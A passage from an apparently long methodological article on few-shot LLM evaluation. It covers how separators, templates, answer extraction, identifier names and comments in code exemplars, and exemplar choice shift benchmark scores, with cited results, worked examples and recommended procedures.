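(The paper's summary gives Qwen's lowest MMLU score as 41.5%, but the full results include a 40.1%.)

On CommonsenseQA, the larger Llama model's scores varied at least as much as the smaller one's. Some of these ranges are wide because of a single separator. Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with every separator except the question mark, which gave 65.0%. On MMLU, the variation was spread across more of the separators, with standard deviations of about four to six points.

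In the full MMLU results from Su and colleagues, the 70B model always comes first if all the models use the same separator. Among the three smaller models, Qwen leads with 25 of the separator characters and Gemma with five, including the line break. Llama 3.1 8B never leads, and could come first only if each model had a different separator. Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but these results support a weaker claim.

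The prompts were also slightly unusual. The published settings put no space or other character between the answer label and the answer, and the 30 characters don't include the blank line. The results are good evidence that a poor separator can do a lot of damage, but they don't show how much the choice of separator matters in a conventional layout.

The team tried two remedies. The first was to name the separator in the instruction, for example by adding that the questions are "separated by" a given character. This raised the average accuracy over the 30 characters by 1.5 to 27.9 points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. The gap between the best and worst character narrowed in only five of the nine cases, although Su and colleagues describe the result as better robustness. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, the gap widened from 29 points to 46.

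The second remedy, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on data with varied separators, didn't help. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the model's MMLU score already varied by only about one point with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also recommends the line break and the exclamation mark as separators. The line break is the more natural choice, though Qwen scored 52.5% on MMLU with it and 65.0% with the exclamation mark.

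### Newer models, and whether exemplars help

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to prompts that preserved their meaning. One group of changes added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. In zero-shot tests on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst of these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The losses were between 5 and 17 points for three Qwen3 models and between 6 and 22 for three Llama models. The two commercial models lost more when the changes affected the words themselves, through typing errors, deleted or split words, or extra spaces. The worst change of that kind lowered their accuracy by an average of six to nine points.

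A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Two closely matched models swapping places is enough to alter the ranking, so the effect is smaller than that figure suggests. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their sensitivity estimates as upper bounds.

Exemplars might make the format matter less, because they show the model what kind of answer should follow. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* by measuring how much different combinations of words contributed to a model's score for the correct answer, instead of comparing accuracies. They masked combinations of words in a question and its options and recorded how the score changed. They then repeated the measurement with a slightly different template, such as "ANSWER::" in place of "Answer:",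 and compared the contributions.

Across 50 open models, instruction-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Exemplars reduced sensitivity in every model tested with them, and the first exemplar usually accounted for most of the reduction. However, the team tested exemplars with only one pair of templates. The few-shot prompts also began with an instruction that the zero-shot templates lacked, which may explain part of the improvement.

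Results based on accuracy are more mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that model rankings were generally steadier with exemplars, but that adding characters around the prompt was especially harmful in few-shot tests. Su and colleagues found that the choice between a space and a line break as the separator made a large difference with anywhere from two to ten exemplars. One or two exemplars probably help show a model what kind of answer is expected, but the layout still matters.

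### Two causes of a low score

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, but 15 of the correct responses lack the "Final answer:" line that the extraction program needs. The reported score is then 80 − 15 = 65.

The table compares this template, A, with two others:

| Template | Problems solved | Correct answers missed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 78 |
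| C | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A and B appear to differ by 13 points, although the model solves the same number of problems with both. A and C appear equal, although the model solves 13 fewer problems with C. A better extraction rule would correct the score for A but would hardly change the score for C.

Leaving unparsed responses out of the total doesn't reliably fix the score, which can end up too low or too high. With template A, if the program misses only those 15 responses, leaving them out gives 65 out of 85, or 76%, which is still too low. If the 15 responses had instead run out of space before reaching an answer, the true score would be 65%, and 76% would be too high.

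Rules for extracting answers can fail at very different rates across models and benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching rule failed on 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's responses on ARC-Challenge but on 25.2% on GPQA. In *ABCD* (2026), the first extraction rule worked on over 95% of responses from most models but on only 70 to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of missing spaces. Number formats also cause errors. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), one widely available program for a multilingual mathematics test treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. It would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

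Sometimes extraction fails because the model didn't follow the format instruction. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that most extraction failures on MATH came from responses without the boxed answer the prompt required. If another program will read the answers in real use, leaving out the box is a real failure. It should still be counted separately, because ignoring a format instruction is a different problem from being unable to do the mathematics.

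### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and compared two scoring methods. The usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options on multiple-choice questions, and uses a program to extract the answer on MATH. In the alternative, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the response matches the correct answer.

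With the usual scoring, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a mistake, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.) One template includes an instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that position don't reliably show which option it would choose. This may be why a capable model scored no better than random guessing.

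Model rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means that they always agree and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods. Including three commercial models raises the judge's figure for GPQA to 0.90, probably because those models are well ahead of the open ones and easy to rank. MATH has all seven models in both columns. Its extraction program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal and was as steady as the judge, so a good extraction rule can be enough.

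Three students marked 600 responses per benchmark by hand to check the judge. They agreed closely with it on most benchmarks, but less closely on questions about stories.

The same hand-marked responses also show that changing the template can change whether an answer is right. On GPQA, 52% of the sampled questions were right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 68% on MATH, where the exemplars also changed with the template. Nearly half of the GPQA questions therefore changed between right and wrong at least once, although Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability. The averages stay steady largely because gains and losses cancel out.

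Sclar and colleagues had already found that the scoring rule explains only part of the effect of formatting. In their tests, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the response had to begin with the expected answer, compared with 11% when scoring compared the probabilities of the options. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a corrected scoring procedure on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, reduced the differences between prompts but didn't remove them.

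The separator results are harder to interpret. Su and colleagues scored the open models by probabilities, so errors in extracting answers from the text can't explain the differences, though Hua and colleagues criticize this method. GPT-4o had to write out its answers, and its MMLU score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@" sign. The software's original rule kept only the first line of each response and didn't extract GPT-4o's answers correctly, so the team wrote a new one. They report only accuracies for GPT-4o, so readers can't tell whether the question mark led the model to give worse answers or caused the new rule to misread them.

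One of their other results does suggest a real effect. In a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, its attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces. That measurement doesn't depend on how anyone scores the answer.

When changing the prompt format shifts a fairly recent model's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions by tens of points, the shift is probably mostly due to faulty scoring. Differences of a few points seem to be real, as do many changes on individual questions. Large swings from changing the separator between exemplars could also be real, since nobody seems to have checked them by rescoring the responses with a judge.

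### A procedure for the template

1. **Write the template before testing.** Use a blank line between exemplars, repeat the same labels in each one and state the form of the answer line in the instruction. The same code should format the exemplars and the test question, so that no stray space separates them. Save the finished prompt exactly as the model receives it, including any chat formatting.

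2. **Read the unparsed responses.** When checking the extraction program on the development questions, look at every response in which it finds no answer, or a large sample if there are many. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a hand check of 500 responses found that extraction failed on 1.3% of them. In nearly half of the failures, the model had given contradictory answers.

3. **Improve the extraction, then freeze it.** A second model can extract answers that simple patterns miss. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for multiple-choice answers and fell back on patterns when it returned nothing. This needs checking too. The team behind *LogicSkills* (2026) sampled 100 extracted answers, had GPT-4o flag doubtful ones, and reviewed those and a few others by hand. They estimate that the extraction was 98 to 99% accurate.

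4. **Run a few equivalent templates.** Three to five is a reasonable number. They can differ in labels, punctuation and the wording of the instruction, but should keep the same exemplars, order and method. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used five variants of each prompt, but for reasoning questions one added exemplars and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. Differences between variants like these combine the effects of format and method.

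5. **Use every template with every model.** One template chosen for its results on a single model may put the others at a disadvantage. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best template was the same for different models on only about 30% of datasets. Report the average, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of unparsed responses for each model. If model M scores 82, 79 and 81 with three templates and N scores 78, 77 and 80, M leads every time, by between one and four points. If N had scored 83 with the third template, the lead would depend on the format, and the evaluator should report that instead of naming a winner.

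## Choosing names and comments in code examples

A Python program gives the same result whether a variable is called `boxes_bought` or `b`, and with or without comments. But the evaluated model reads the names and comments in example programs and may imitate them, so poor names can lower its score even when every example runs correctly. Leaving out comments usually matters less, unless they contain information that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

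### One program in four versions

Take this invented problem: "A garage charges 4 dollars for the first hour and 2 dollars for each hour after that. Ben parks for three and a half hours. How much does he pay?" The benchmark counts part of an hour as a full hour, but the question doesn't mention this. Here is a solution with descriptive names and two comments:

```
import math
first_hour_fee = 4
extra_hour_fee = 2
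hours_parked = 3.5
# Part of an hour counts as a full hour
hours_charged = math.ceil(hours_parked)
# Subtract the first hour
extra_hours = hours_charged - 1
answer = first_hour_fee + extra_hours * extra_hour_fee
```

The second version has no comments:

```
import math
first_hour_fee = 4
extra_hour_fee = 2
hours_parked = 3.5
hours_charged = math.ceil(hours_parked)
extra_hours = hours_charged - 1
answer = first_hour_fee + extra_hours * extra_hour_fee
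```

The third keeps the comments but replaces the identifiers with numbered ones. Only `answer` stays, because the evaluation software reads the result from it:

```
import math
var0 = 4
var1 = 2
var2 = 3.5
# Part of an hour counts as a full hour
var3 = math.ceil(var2)
# Subtract the first hour
var4 = var3 - 1
answer = var0 + var4 * var1
```

The fourth has misleading names:

```
import math
hours_parked = 4
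extra_hours = 2
first_hour_fee = 3.5
# Part of an hour counts as a full hour
extra_hour_fee = math.ceil(first_hour_fee)
# Subtract the first hour
hours_charged = extra_hour_fee - 1
answer = hours_parked + hours_charged * extra_hours
```

All four programs give 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so a check that only runs the code would accept any of them.

The comment "Part of an hour counts as a full hour" states a convention that a reader would otherwise have to infer from `math.ceil`, the function that rounds up. "Subtract the first hour" repeats what the next line shows, at least while the names are descriptive. It becomes more useful in the third version, because `var3 - 1` alone doesn't show why the program subtracts 1.

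### What PAL found in 2022

Gao and colleagues tested names and comments using Codex, a model that is no longer available. They had named the variables in their exemplars by role, such as `num_apples_in_basket`, to keep the generated code linked to the things in the question. They first removed the comments from the exemplars, then also replaced the variable names with random characters.

The paper reports the effect on two tasks: answering questions about a row of colored objects, such as what color the object to the right of the stress ball is, and doing calculations with dates. Removing the comments lowered accuracy slightly, but the programs still did better than chain-of-thought prompting. When the names were also replaced with random ones, the programs did worse than chain-of-thought prompting.

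Gao and colleagues show these results only in a chart, but their main results set a minimum for the drop in accuracy. The full program prompts scored 95.1% on the objects task and 76.2% on the dates task, while chain-of-thought prompts with the same exemplar questions scored 86.3% and 64.8%. The two changes together must therefore have lowered accuracy by more than 8.8 points on objects and 11.4 points on dates.

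This experiment covers only three of the four combinations of names and comments. It has no prompt with random names and the comments left in, so it can't show whether names matter when comments are there to explain the code. An appendix to the paper fills that gap for mathematical word problems. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | not reported | 71.8 |
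| Single letters | 69.0 | 59.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting scored 63.1%, so programs with neither names nor comments were again worse than prose.

Gao and colleagues mention that comments brought no benefit on mathematics when the names were descriptive, so the missing score is probably close to 71.8. If so, descriptive names add 12.8 points without comments (71.8 − 59.0), but only about 2.8 points with them (71.8 − 69.0). Comments add 10 points when the variables are single letters and almost nothing otherwise.

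The wording of the comments probably explains this. In the single-letter programs, a line such as `c = 3` came under the comment "price of each bagel", which gives the same information as a good variable name. In the exemplars about colored objects, the comment "Find the directly right object" came before a line that stored the result in `direct_right`, so removing the comment loses very little.

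*PAL* also tested programs that put the whole calculation on one line, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. (The paper describes this as the level of direct answers, but those scored 19.7%.) The one-line form removes the named intermediate quantities, so the evaluated model has no example of working through a problem in steps. As printed in the paper, it also omits the text of the question, which the longer program repeats at the top, so either change may have caused the drop.

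*Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (2023) compared similar programs as training data rather than as few-shot examples. Programs with descriptive names often did best. Programs that relied on comments for their meaning came next, ahead of programs with neither.

### Renaming identifiers in project code

The most detailed results for newer models come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, they tested four instruction-tuned models on two programming benchmarks, changing one feature of the example code at a time.

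The first benchmark, DevEval, asks a model to complete a function in an existing software project. The team used 1,427 of its tasks. Each prompt included five pieces of code from the same project, which a search program had picked for their similarity to the task. The team then renamed the identifiers in several ways:

- A program replaced function names with `function0`, `function1` and so on, or variable names with `var0`, `var1` and so on, or both.
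- Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, gave the variables concise standard names, or longer ones of about three words.
- A program replaced the variable names with common names that had nothing to do with their purpose, or with three such names joined together.

These are the pass@1 scores on DevEval, in percent:

| Names in the examples | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
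|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.91 | 24.67 | 36.79 | 26.70 |
| Numbered functions | 31.60 | 22.78 | 31.18 | 19.69 |
| Numbered variables | 31.74 | 20.25 | 31.04 | 16.33 |
| Both numbered | 25.58 | 17.66 | 26.91 | 16.26 |
| Concise, by a model | 27.89 | 17.52 | 27.05 | 11.07 |
| Longer, by a model | 33.57 | 19.55 | 29.78 | 17.03 |
| Common but unrelated | 23.27 | 16.05 | 22.78 | 10.37 |
| Three unrelated, joined | 26.84 | 18.08 | 27.33 | 14.86 |
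| No examples | 14.86 | 11.42 | 15.21 | 12.89 |

The original examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 23 points. Numbering both functions and variables removed 12 of those points. The other three models lost between 7 and 10 points.

Some of this loss comes from missing information rather than reduced readability. In a software project, the model needs a function's name to call it. If the examples call a function `encode_digest` and the team renames it `function0`, the model can no longer find the real name in them. Another of the team's experiments shows how useful such information is. They took weaker examples found by a simple keyword search and added one of the task's tests and the names of the functions and variables used in the correct solution. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 19.62% to 27.65% on the experiment's 586 tasks. A self-contained arithmetic program doesn't call outside functions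 like these, so numbered names would probably do less damage there than on DevEval.

The strangest result is that concise names, though meaningful, lowered every model's score by 2.7 to 5.3 points more than numbered variables did. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference is in the same direction for all four models and amounts to 55 tasks for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-Coder did worse with concisely renamed examples than with no examples.

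Li and colleagues conclude that a name's meaning matters more than its length or style. They attribute the longer names' better results on DevEval to their closer resemblance to the original names. But `var0` did better than the concise names, even though it presumably resembles the originals less. This is possibly because a plausible new name looks like a real part of the project, so a model might copy it into its answer as an argument name and cause an error, whereas `var0` is obviously a placeholder. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

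### When the example is the answer

The second benchmark consisted of 362 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The drops were much larger, but the example code was the correct solution to the same puzzle the model had to solve. The prompt template, however, presents examples as solutions to other questions with similar algorithms. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model recognizes and reuses an answer already in its prompt.

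The team chose this setup because ordinary examples hadn't helped. They had first given each model five solved puzzles that resembled the test puzzle, which is much closer to what an evaluator would do. With these examples, GPT-4o-mini scored between 39.8% and 41.4% on the Python puzzles, compared with 39.8% without any. Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder did slightly worse with them. The models' programs also didn't become significantly more similar to the examples. The team didn't rename anything in those examples, so the study doesn't show how names affect ordinary solved puzzles.

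The table gives pass@1 on the Python puzzles, in percent, when the example was the puzzle's own solution. It also includes changes to the layout and wording of the code:

| Change to the solution | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.45 | 86.46 | 98.62 | 63.54 |
| Numbered functions | 69.34 | 82.87 | 96.69 | 55.52 |
| Numbered variables | 61.88 | 62.98 | 93.09 | 41.44 |
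| Both numbered | 58.29 | 55.52 | 89.23 | 42.54 |
| Concise names, by a model | 77.90 | 86.19 | 98.62 | 68.23 |
| Longer names, by a model | 70.44 | 81.22 | 96.41 | 54.42 |
| Common but unrelated names | 56.08 | 60.50 | 85.64 | 37.29 |
| Three unrelated names, joined | 53.59 | 56.08 | 84.25 | 35.36 |
| No indentation | 77.62 | 83.98 | 94.48 | 64.09 |
| No line breaks | 72.10 | 81.49 | 93.92 | 73.20 |
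| Code as a list of symbols | 67.13 | 71.27 | 87.02 | 79.01 |
| Code in ordinary words | 79.01 | 72.93 | 92.27 | 66.02 |
| Loops rewritten | 69.06 | 85.08 | 97.51 | 59.94 |
| No example | 39.78 | 38.40 | 55.25 | 30.94 |

The paper's summary attributes a drop of up to 30 points to the loss of descriptive variable names. That figure comes from Qwen2.5 7B with both variables and functions numbered. With only the variables numbered, the model lost about 23 points in Python and 27 in Java.

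Concise names did almost no harm here, and DeepSeek-Coder gained nearly five points from them. Puzzle solutions usually have short names already, so the renamed code looked much like the original. Longer names did worse, although they described the variables in more detail.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini had the solution in its prompt with numbered variable names. It reproduced most of the program but failed the tests because it got a condition slightly wrong. Models make this kind of mistake when they copy an answer without understanding its purpose. An ordinary exemplar doesn't contain the answer to the test problem, so a drop of 20 or 30 points is a poor estimate of how much bad names would lower scores in an evaluation.

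### Layout

Changing the layout raised some scores and lowered others. The most drastic change, which turned the solution into a list of separate symbols and words, raised DeepSeek-Coder's score by 15 points in Python and 17 in Java, but lowered the other three models' scores by 11 to 15 points in Python. DeepSeek-Coder may have written its own version when the code looked normal and reassembled the given solution when it saw the list. That would fit its low score of 64% with an intact solution in the prompt, but the study doesn't settle whether this is the cause.

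The improvement also didn't carry over to DevEval, where the answer wasn't among the examples. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 26.70% to 22.78% with the list. All three layout changes lowered every model's score on DevEval, by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Removing the indentation lowered scores the least, even though Python code can't run without it.

Li and colleagues write that models are more sensitive to layout in Java than in Python, but their table only weakly supports this. With the code as a list, GPT-4o-mini lost about one point more in Java than in Python, while both Qwen models lost more in Python. Ordinary layout is the sensible choice in either language unless an unusual one clearly improves every compared model's results on development questions.

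### Misleading names

Names that suggest the wrong meaning are generally worse than names with no meaning. In Li and colleagues' results, the four models scored lower with unrelated names than with numbered variables in 23 of 24 comparisons on DevEval and both versions of the LeetCode test.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found the same pattern when the names were in the code that a model had to complete. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent:

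| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Anonymous names lowered scores by at most about four points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. Confusing names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. Names in an exemplar affect the code the model has to write only indirectly, so their effect should be smaller, but it is probably in the same direction.

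Misleading names like those in the fourth garage program are more likely to come from editing a draft than from a deliberate choice. Suppose the author model stores the parking time in `hours_parked`, and the checker then adds the rounding to that line. The variable now holds 4, although Ben parked for 3.5 hours. The program still gives the right answer, so running it again won't reveal the problem.

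### What the comments contain

Findings on the value of comments differ largely because the comments tested contain different things. Removing a repeated step has little effect, but removing the question can make results much worse.

*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (Puerto, Tutek and colleagues, 2024) used questions whose answers depend on rules, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A model first translated each question and its source text into code, with variables for the main facts, `if` statements for the rules, and the original sentences as comments. The model then answered in prose based on the code, without running it.

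When the team removed the comments, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 to 16.7 points lower on four sets of questions. These comments contained the original test question, so without them the model had only a translation that might have left something out. The result shows that a model needs to see the question, but it is little evidence about the effect of explanatory comments in solved examples.

With the comments in place, replacing the names with anonymous ones lowered scores by only 1.6 to 6.6 points. The team ran each of these tests once. In repeated runs of the full prompt, scores had standard deviations of about 1 to 4 points, so the smaller losses could be due to chance. The team also replaced the code with unrelated code and kept the comments. On three of the four sets, this lowered scores less than keeping the right code and removing the comments.

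*The Magic of IF* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found even smaller effects from names. The researchers used Codex to fill in a missing event in a short story, with no solved examples. The prompt represented each event as a function and gave the story's sentences as comments. Changing function names such as `hypothesis` to `functionB` raised one measure of similarity to the reference answers and slightly lowered three others. Mixing up the order of events in the code clearly lowered all four. Similarly, single-letter names in *PAL*'s programs mattered little once comments supplied the meaning.

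Comments can also repeat the instructions. *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that described 132 language tasks in code-like form. Each prompt had a docstring (text at the top of a function that explains what it does), and most had comments. The team measured ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. Removing the docstrings and comments lowered it from 0.354 to 0.335 for CodeGen 6B and from 0.297 to 0.269 for BLOOM 7B. The loss may have been small because the team had tried to put everything in the docstring into the code as well. These prompts had no solved examples either.

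In another test, Mishra and colleagues used prompts that consisted of two solved cases written as function calls, without instructions, so the function's name was the only description of the task. Replacing a descriptive name with `func` lowered ROUGE-L for all four models, by between 0.006 and 0.036. The models were small and had no instruction tuning, but the result suggests that a function name is worth choosing carefully when it serves as the instruction.

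The most direct test of comments in solved examples comes from robotics. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, had GPT-3 write programs for household tasks in a simulator, such as heating salmon in a microwave. The prompt contained three example programs, with comments that named the next goal, such as "grab salmon", before the actions that achieved it. Some versions also had checks that let the program recover from a failed step. The team ran 10 tasks five times each:

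| Example programs | Tasks completed | Actions that could run |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and checks | 34% | 84% |
| Checks only | 30% | 65% |
| Comments only | 28% | 82% |
| Neither | 18% | 68% |

Each row has only 50 runs, so the difference between 34% and 30% is two runs, too few to mean much. The larger drop without checks is five runs. The share of actions that could run is better evidence, because it fell by 14 to 19 points and varied little between repetitions. Naming each goal first may have helped GPT-3 keep to a sensible sequence of actions. A newer model might plan the sequence without this help.

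### Comments in the model's own answer

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects, but they placed the comments at the start of the answer a weaker model was about to write, not in exemplars. A stronger model had written these comments for its own solution to the same problem.

When the stronger model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by an average of 17.2 points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. The team also had a model change one step in the correct comments. Qwen3 8B scored 53.6% without comments, 70.8% with correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. With the altered comments, the other three models also lost all or nearly all of the gain.

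These comments outline a solution to the test problem, so putting them in a prompt would give away part of the answer. Exemplars cover other problems, so the gain and the loss should both be much smaller there.

In a part of the study more relevant to exemplars, Pan and colleagues told 14 models how to comment their code and found that the same instruction helped some and harmed others. Banning comments lowered GPT-5.4-Nano's pass@1 from 59.6% to 46.1% and Gemma 4 E4B's from 53.7% to 39.2%, while most of the other models' scores changed little. The three models with the largest drops usually begin their programs with a block of comments, which they may use to plan the solution.

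Exemplars without comments could have a similar effect if they lead a model to leave comments out. The effect would probably be weaker, since an example is less forceful than an instruction, and the study didn't test it. Still, an evaluator who strips comments to save space could put some models at a disadvantage. Exemplars don't need heavy commenting either, since models with very similar scores differ greatly in how much they comment. Two models that both solved about 81% of the problems spent 0.1% and 71.4% of their output on comments.

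### Rules for names and comments

The evidence from solved examples is old or comes from unusual setups, so these rules are reasonable defaults more than measured optima.

1. Name each variable after the thing it represents in the question. `extra_hours` is better than `x`, and also better than `number_of_additional_hours_after_the_first`. Keep the intermediate steps on separate lines so that each quantity has a name.

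2. After any edit, check that every name still matches its value. In the edited garage program, `hours_parked` should become `hours_charged`. If no good name comes to mind, a neutral one is safer than a misleading one.

3. Leave real names alone. Functions, arguments and classes that the evaluated model must use need their exact names, and so does the variable that holds the final answer. In project code, don't let a model tidy the other names either, since that did more harm than numbering the variables on DevEval.

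4. If a set of self-contained programs does need renaming, have a program confirm that only the names have changed. Li and colleagues compared the structure of the code before and after, and ran the tests again.

5. Write a comment when it adds something the code doesn't make obvious. This could be a convention, a condition that makes a shortcut valid, or the reason for leaving something out. One of the *PAL* exemplars counts vegetables in a list of household objects and notes that it isn't counting the chair, tables or fridges. In the garage program, the comment about part hours should stay and the one about subtracting the first hour can go.

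6. If short names are unavoidable, for example because a formula has standard symbols, explain each one in a comment. In *PAL*, this recovered 10 of the 12.8 points that single letters had cost.

7. Read the comments as carefully as the code. Running a program can't reveal a false comment. If a comment calls for rounding down and the code rounds up, the example shows two conventions and the evaluated model may follow either.

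8. Use ordinary indentation and line breaks, and comment all the exemplars in a similar way.

An evaluator can test whether names and comments matter for a particular model by running all four combinations on the development questions. All four prompts use the same example questions and calculations in the same order. Suppose the scores are 80% with descriptive names and comments, 79% with descriptive names alone, 78% with numbered variables and comments, and 70% with neither. Descriptive names then add nine points without comments but only two with them. Either descriptive names or comments would be enough for that model, but removing both would be a mistake.

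## Comparing two methods fairly

Evaluators often use few-shot prompts to compare two ways of solving the same problems, such as reasoning in prose and writing a program. Each method needs exemplars in its own format, so changing the method also changes the exemplars. If the new method has better exemplars, they may account for part of its improvement.

### When the gain comes from the exemplars

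Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, introduced a program-writing method that is nearly the same as PAL. With their program exemplars, Codex scored 71.6% on GSM8K, compared with 63.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. When they replaced the descriptive variable names in the exemplars with letters such as `a` and `b`, the score fell to 60.2%, so the same method was now 2.9 points behind chain-of-thought prompting instead of 8.5 points ahead.

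Poor exemplars for the older method can also make a new method look good. Mathstral scored about ten points lower when prompted with the dataset's solutions to GSM8K problems, so a new method could beat that baseline by about ten points just by leaving those solutions out.

### PAL and Program of Thoughts

Both methods appeared in late 2022 and both teams mainly used Codex, but they chose their examples differently. Gao and colleagues took the problems from earlier chain-of-thought prompts where these existed and rewrote the solutions as programs. Otherwise they picked problems at random and used the same ones for the chain-of-thought and program prompts. They criticize Program of Thoughts for choosing examples specially for each benchmark, because this makes it hard to separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of the chosen examples.

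Chen and colleagues' account supports this criticism. They generally wrote 10 to 20 exemplars, compared different selections on a small validation set and kept the best four to eight. In describing the chain-of-thought baselines, they don't mention a similar search. They didn't use test answers to choose exemplars, so any improvement should carry over to new questions, but a search might have improved the chain-of-thought prompts too.

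If the accuracy of exemplar sets varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the best of ten random sets will on average score 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, above the average set. The real benefit of the search would be smaller, because a small validation set won't reliably identify the best one. By this rough estimate, the search might explain a point or two of the 8.5-point gain, unless Codex was much more sensitive than Llama to the choice of exemplars.

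Chen and colleagues also compared their results with PAL's on six sets of arithmetic word problems. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | PAL | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SVAMP | 79.4 | 85.2 |
| ASDiv | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| AddSub | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| MultiArith | 99.2 | 99.5 |

"Program of Thoughts Prompting" concludes that its method is generally better than PAL. But the two methods are so similar that the gaps of nearly six points on SVAMP and ASDiv probably come from the exemplars or from other details of the prompts and scoring. The baselines also differ, since Codex with chain-of-thought prompting scored 65.6% on GSM8K in the PAL experiments and 63.1% in the Program of Thoughts experiments. The advantage of programs over prose therefore ranges from 6.0 to 8.9 points, depending on which paper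 supplies each number.

Gao and colleagues ran several checks that make their comparison more convincing. Programs scored about 38 points higher than prose on GSM-Hard. The small numbers in the prose exemplars explained little of this gap, since using large numbers raised the prose score only from 23.3% to 23.8%. The team also tried exemplars that contained the same kind of programs plus their answers, and had Codex work out the result itself instead of running its code. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, so having code in the prompt wasn't enough to produce the gain.

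They also ran the mathematics benchmarks with three random exemplar orders. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 1.10 points for prose and 0.16 for programs, both much less than the 6.4-point gap between the two methods. But reordering the same exemplars doesn't show what would happen with exemplars based on other problems.

The result of a well-matched comparison may also hold for only some models. With OpenAI's text-davinci-001, prose scored 26.5% on GSM8K and programs scored 8.6%. With the later text-davinci-003, programs scored higher, at 69.8% compared with 65.3% for prose.

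### What the evaluator can hold equal

This table lists the main features to match and what usually still differs between prose and programs:

| Feature | How to match it | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The same questions in the same order | Some questions suit one format better |
| Content | The same steps and conventions | Prose gives the result of each step, while a program leaves it to the interpreter |
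| Author | One author writes both versions | The author may be better at one format |
| Length | The same number of steps | The number of words or tokens |
| Tuning effort | The same number of drafts and trial runs | Other people may already have refined one format for years |

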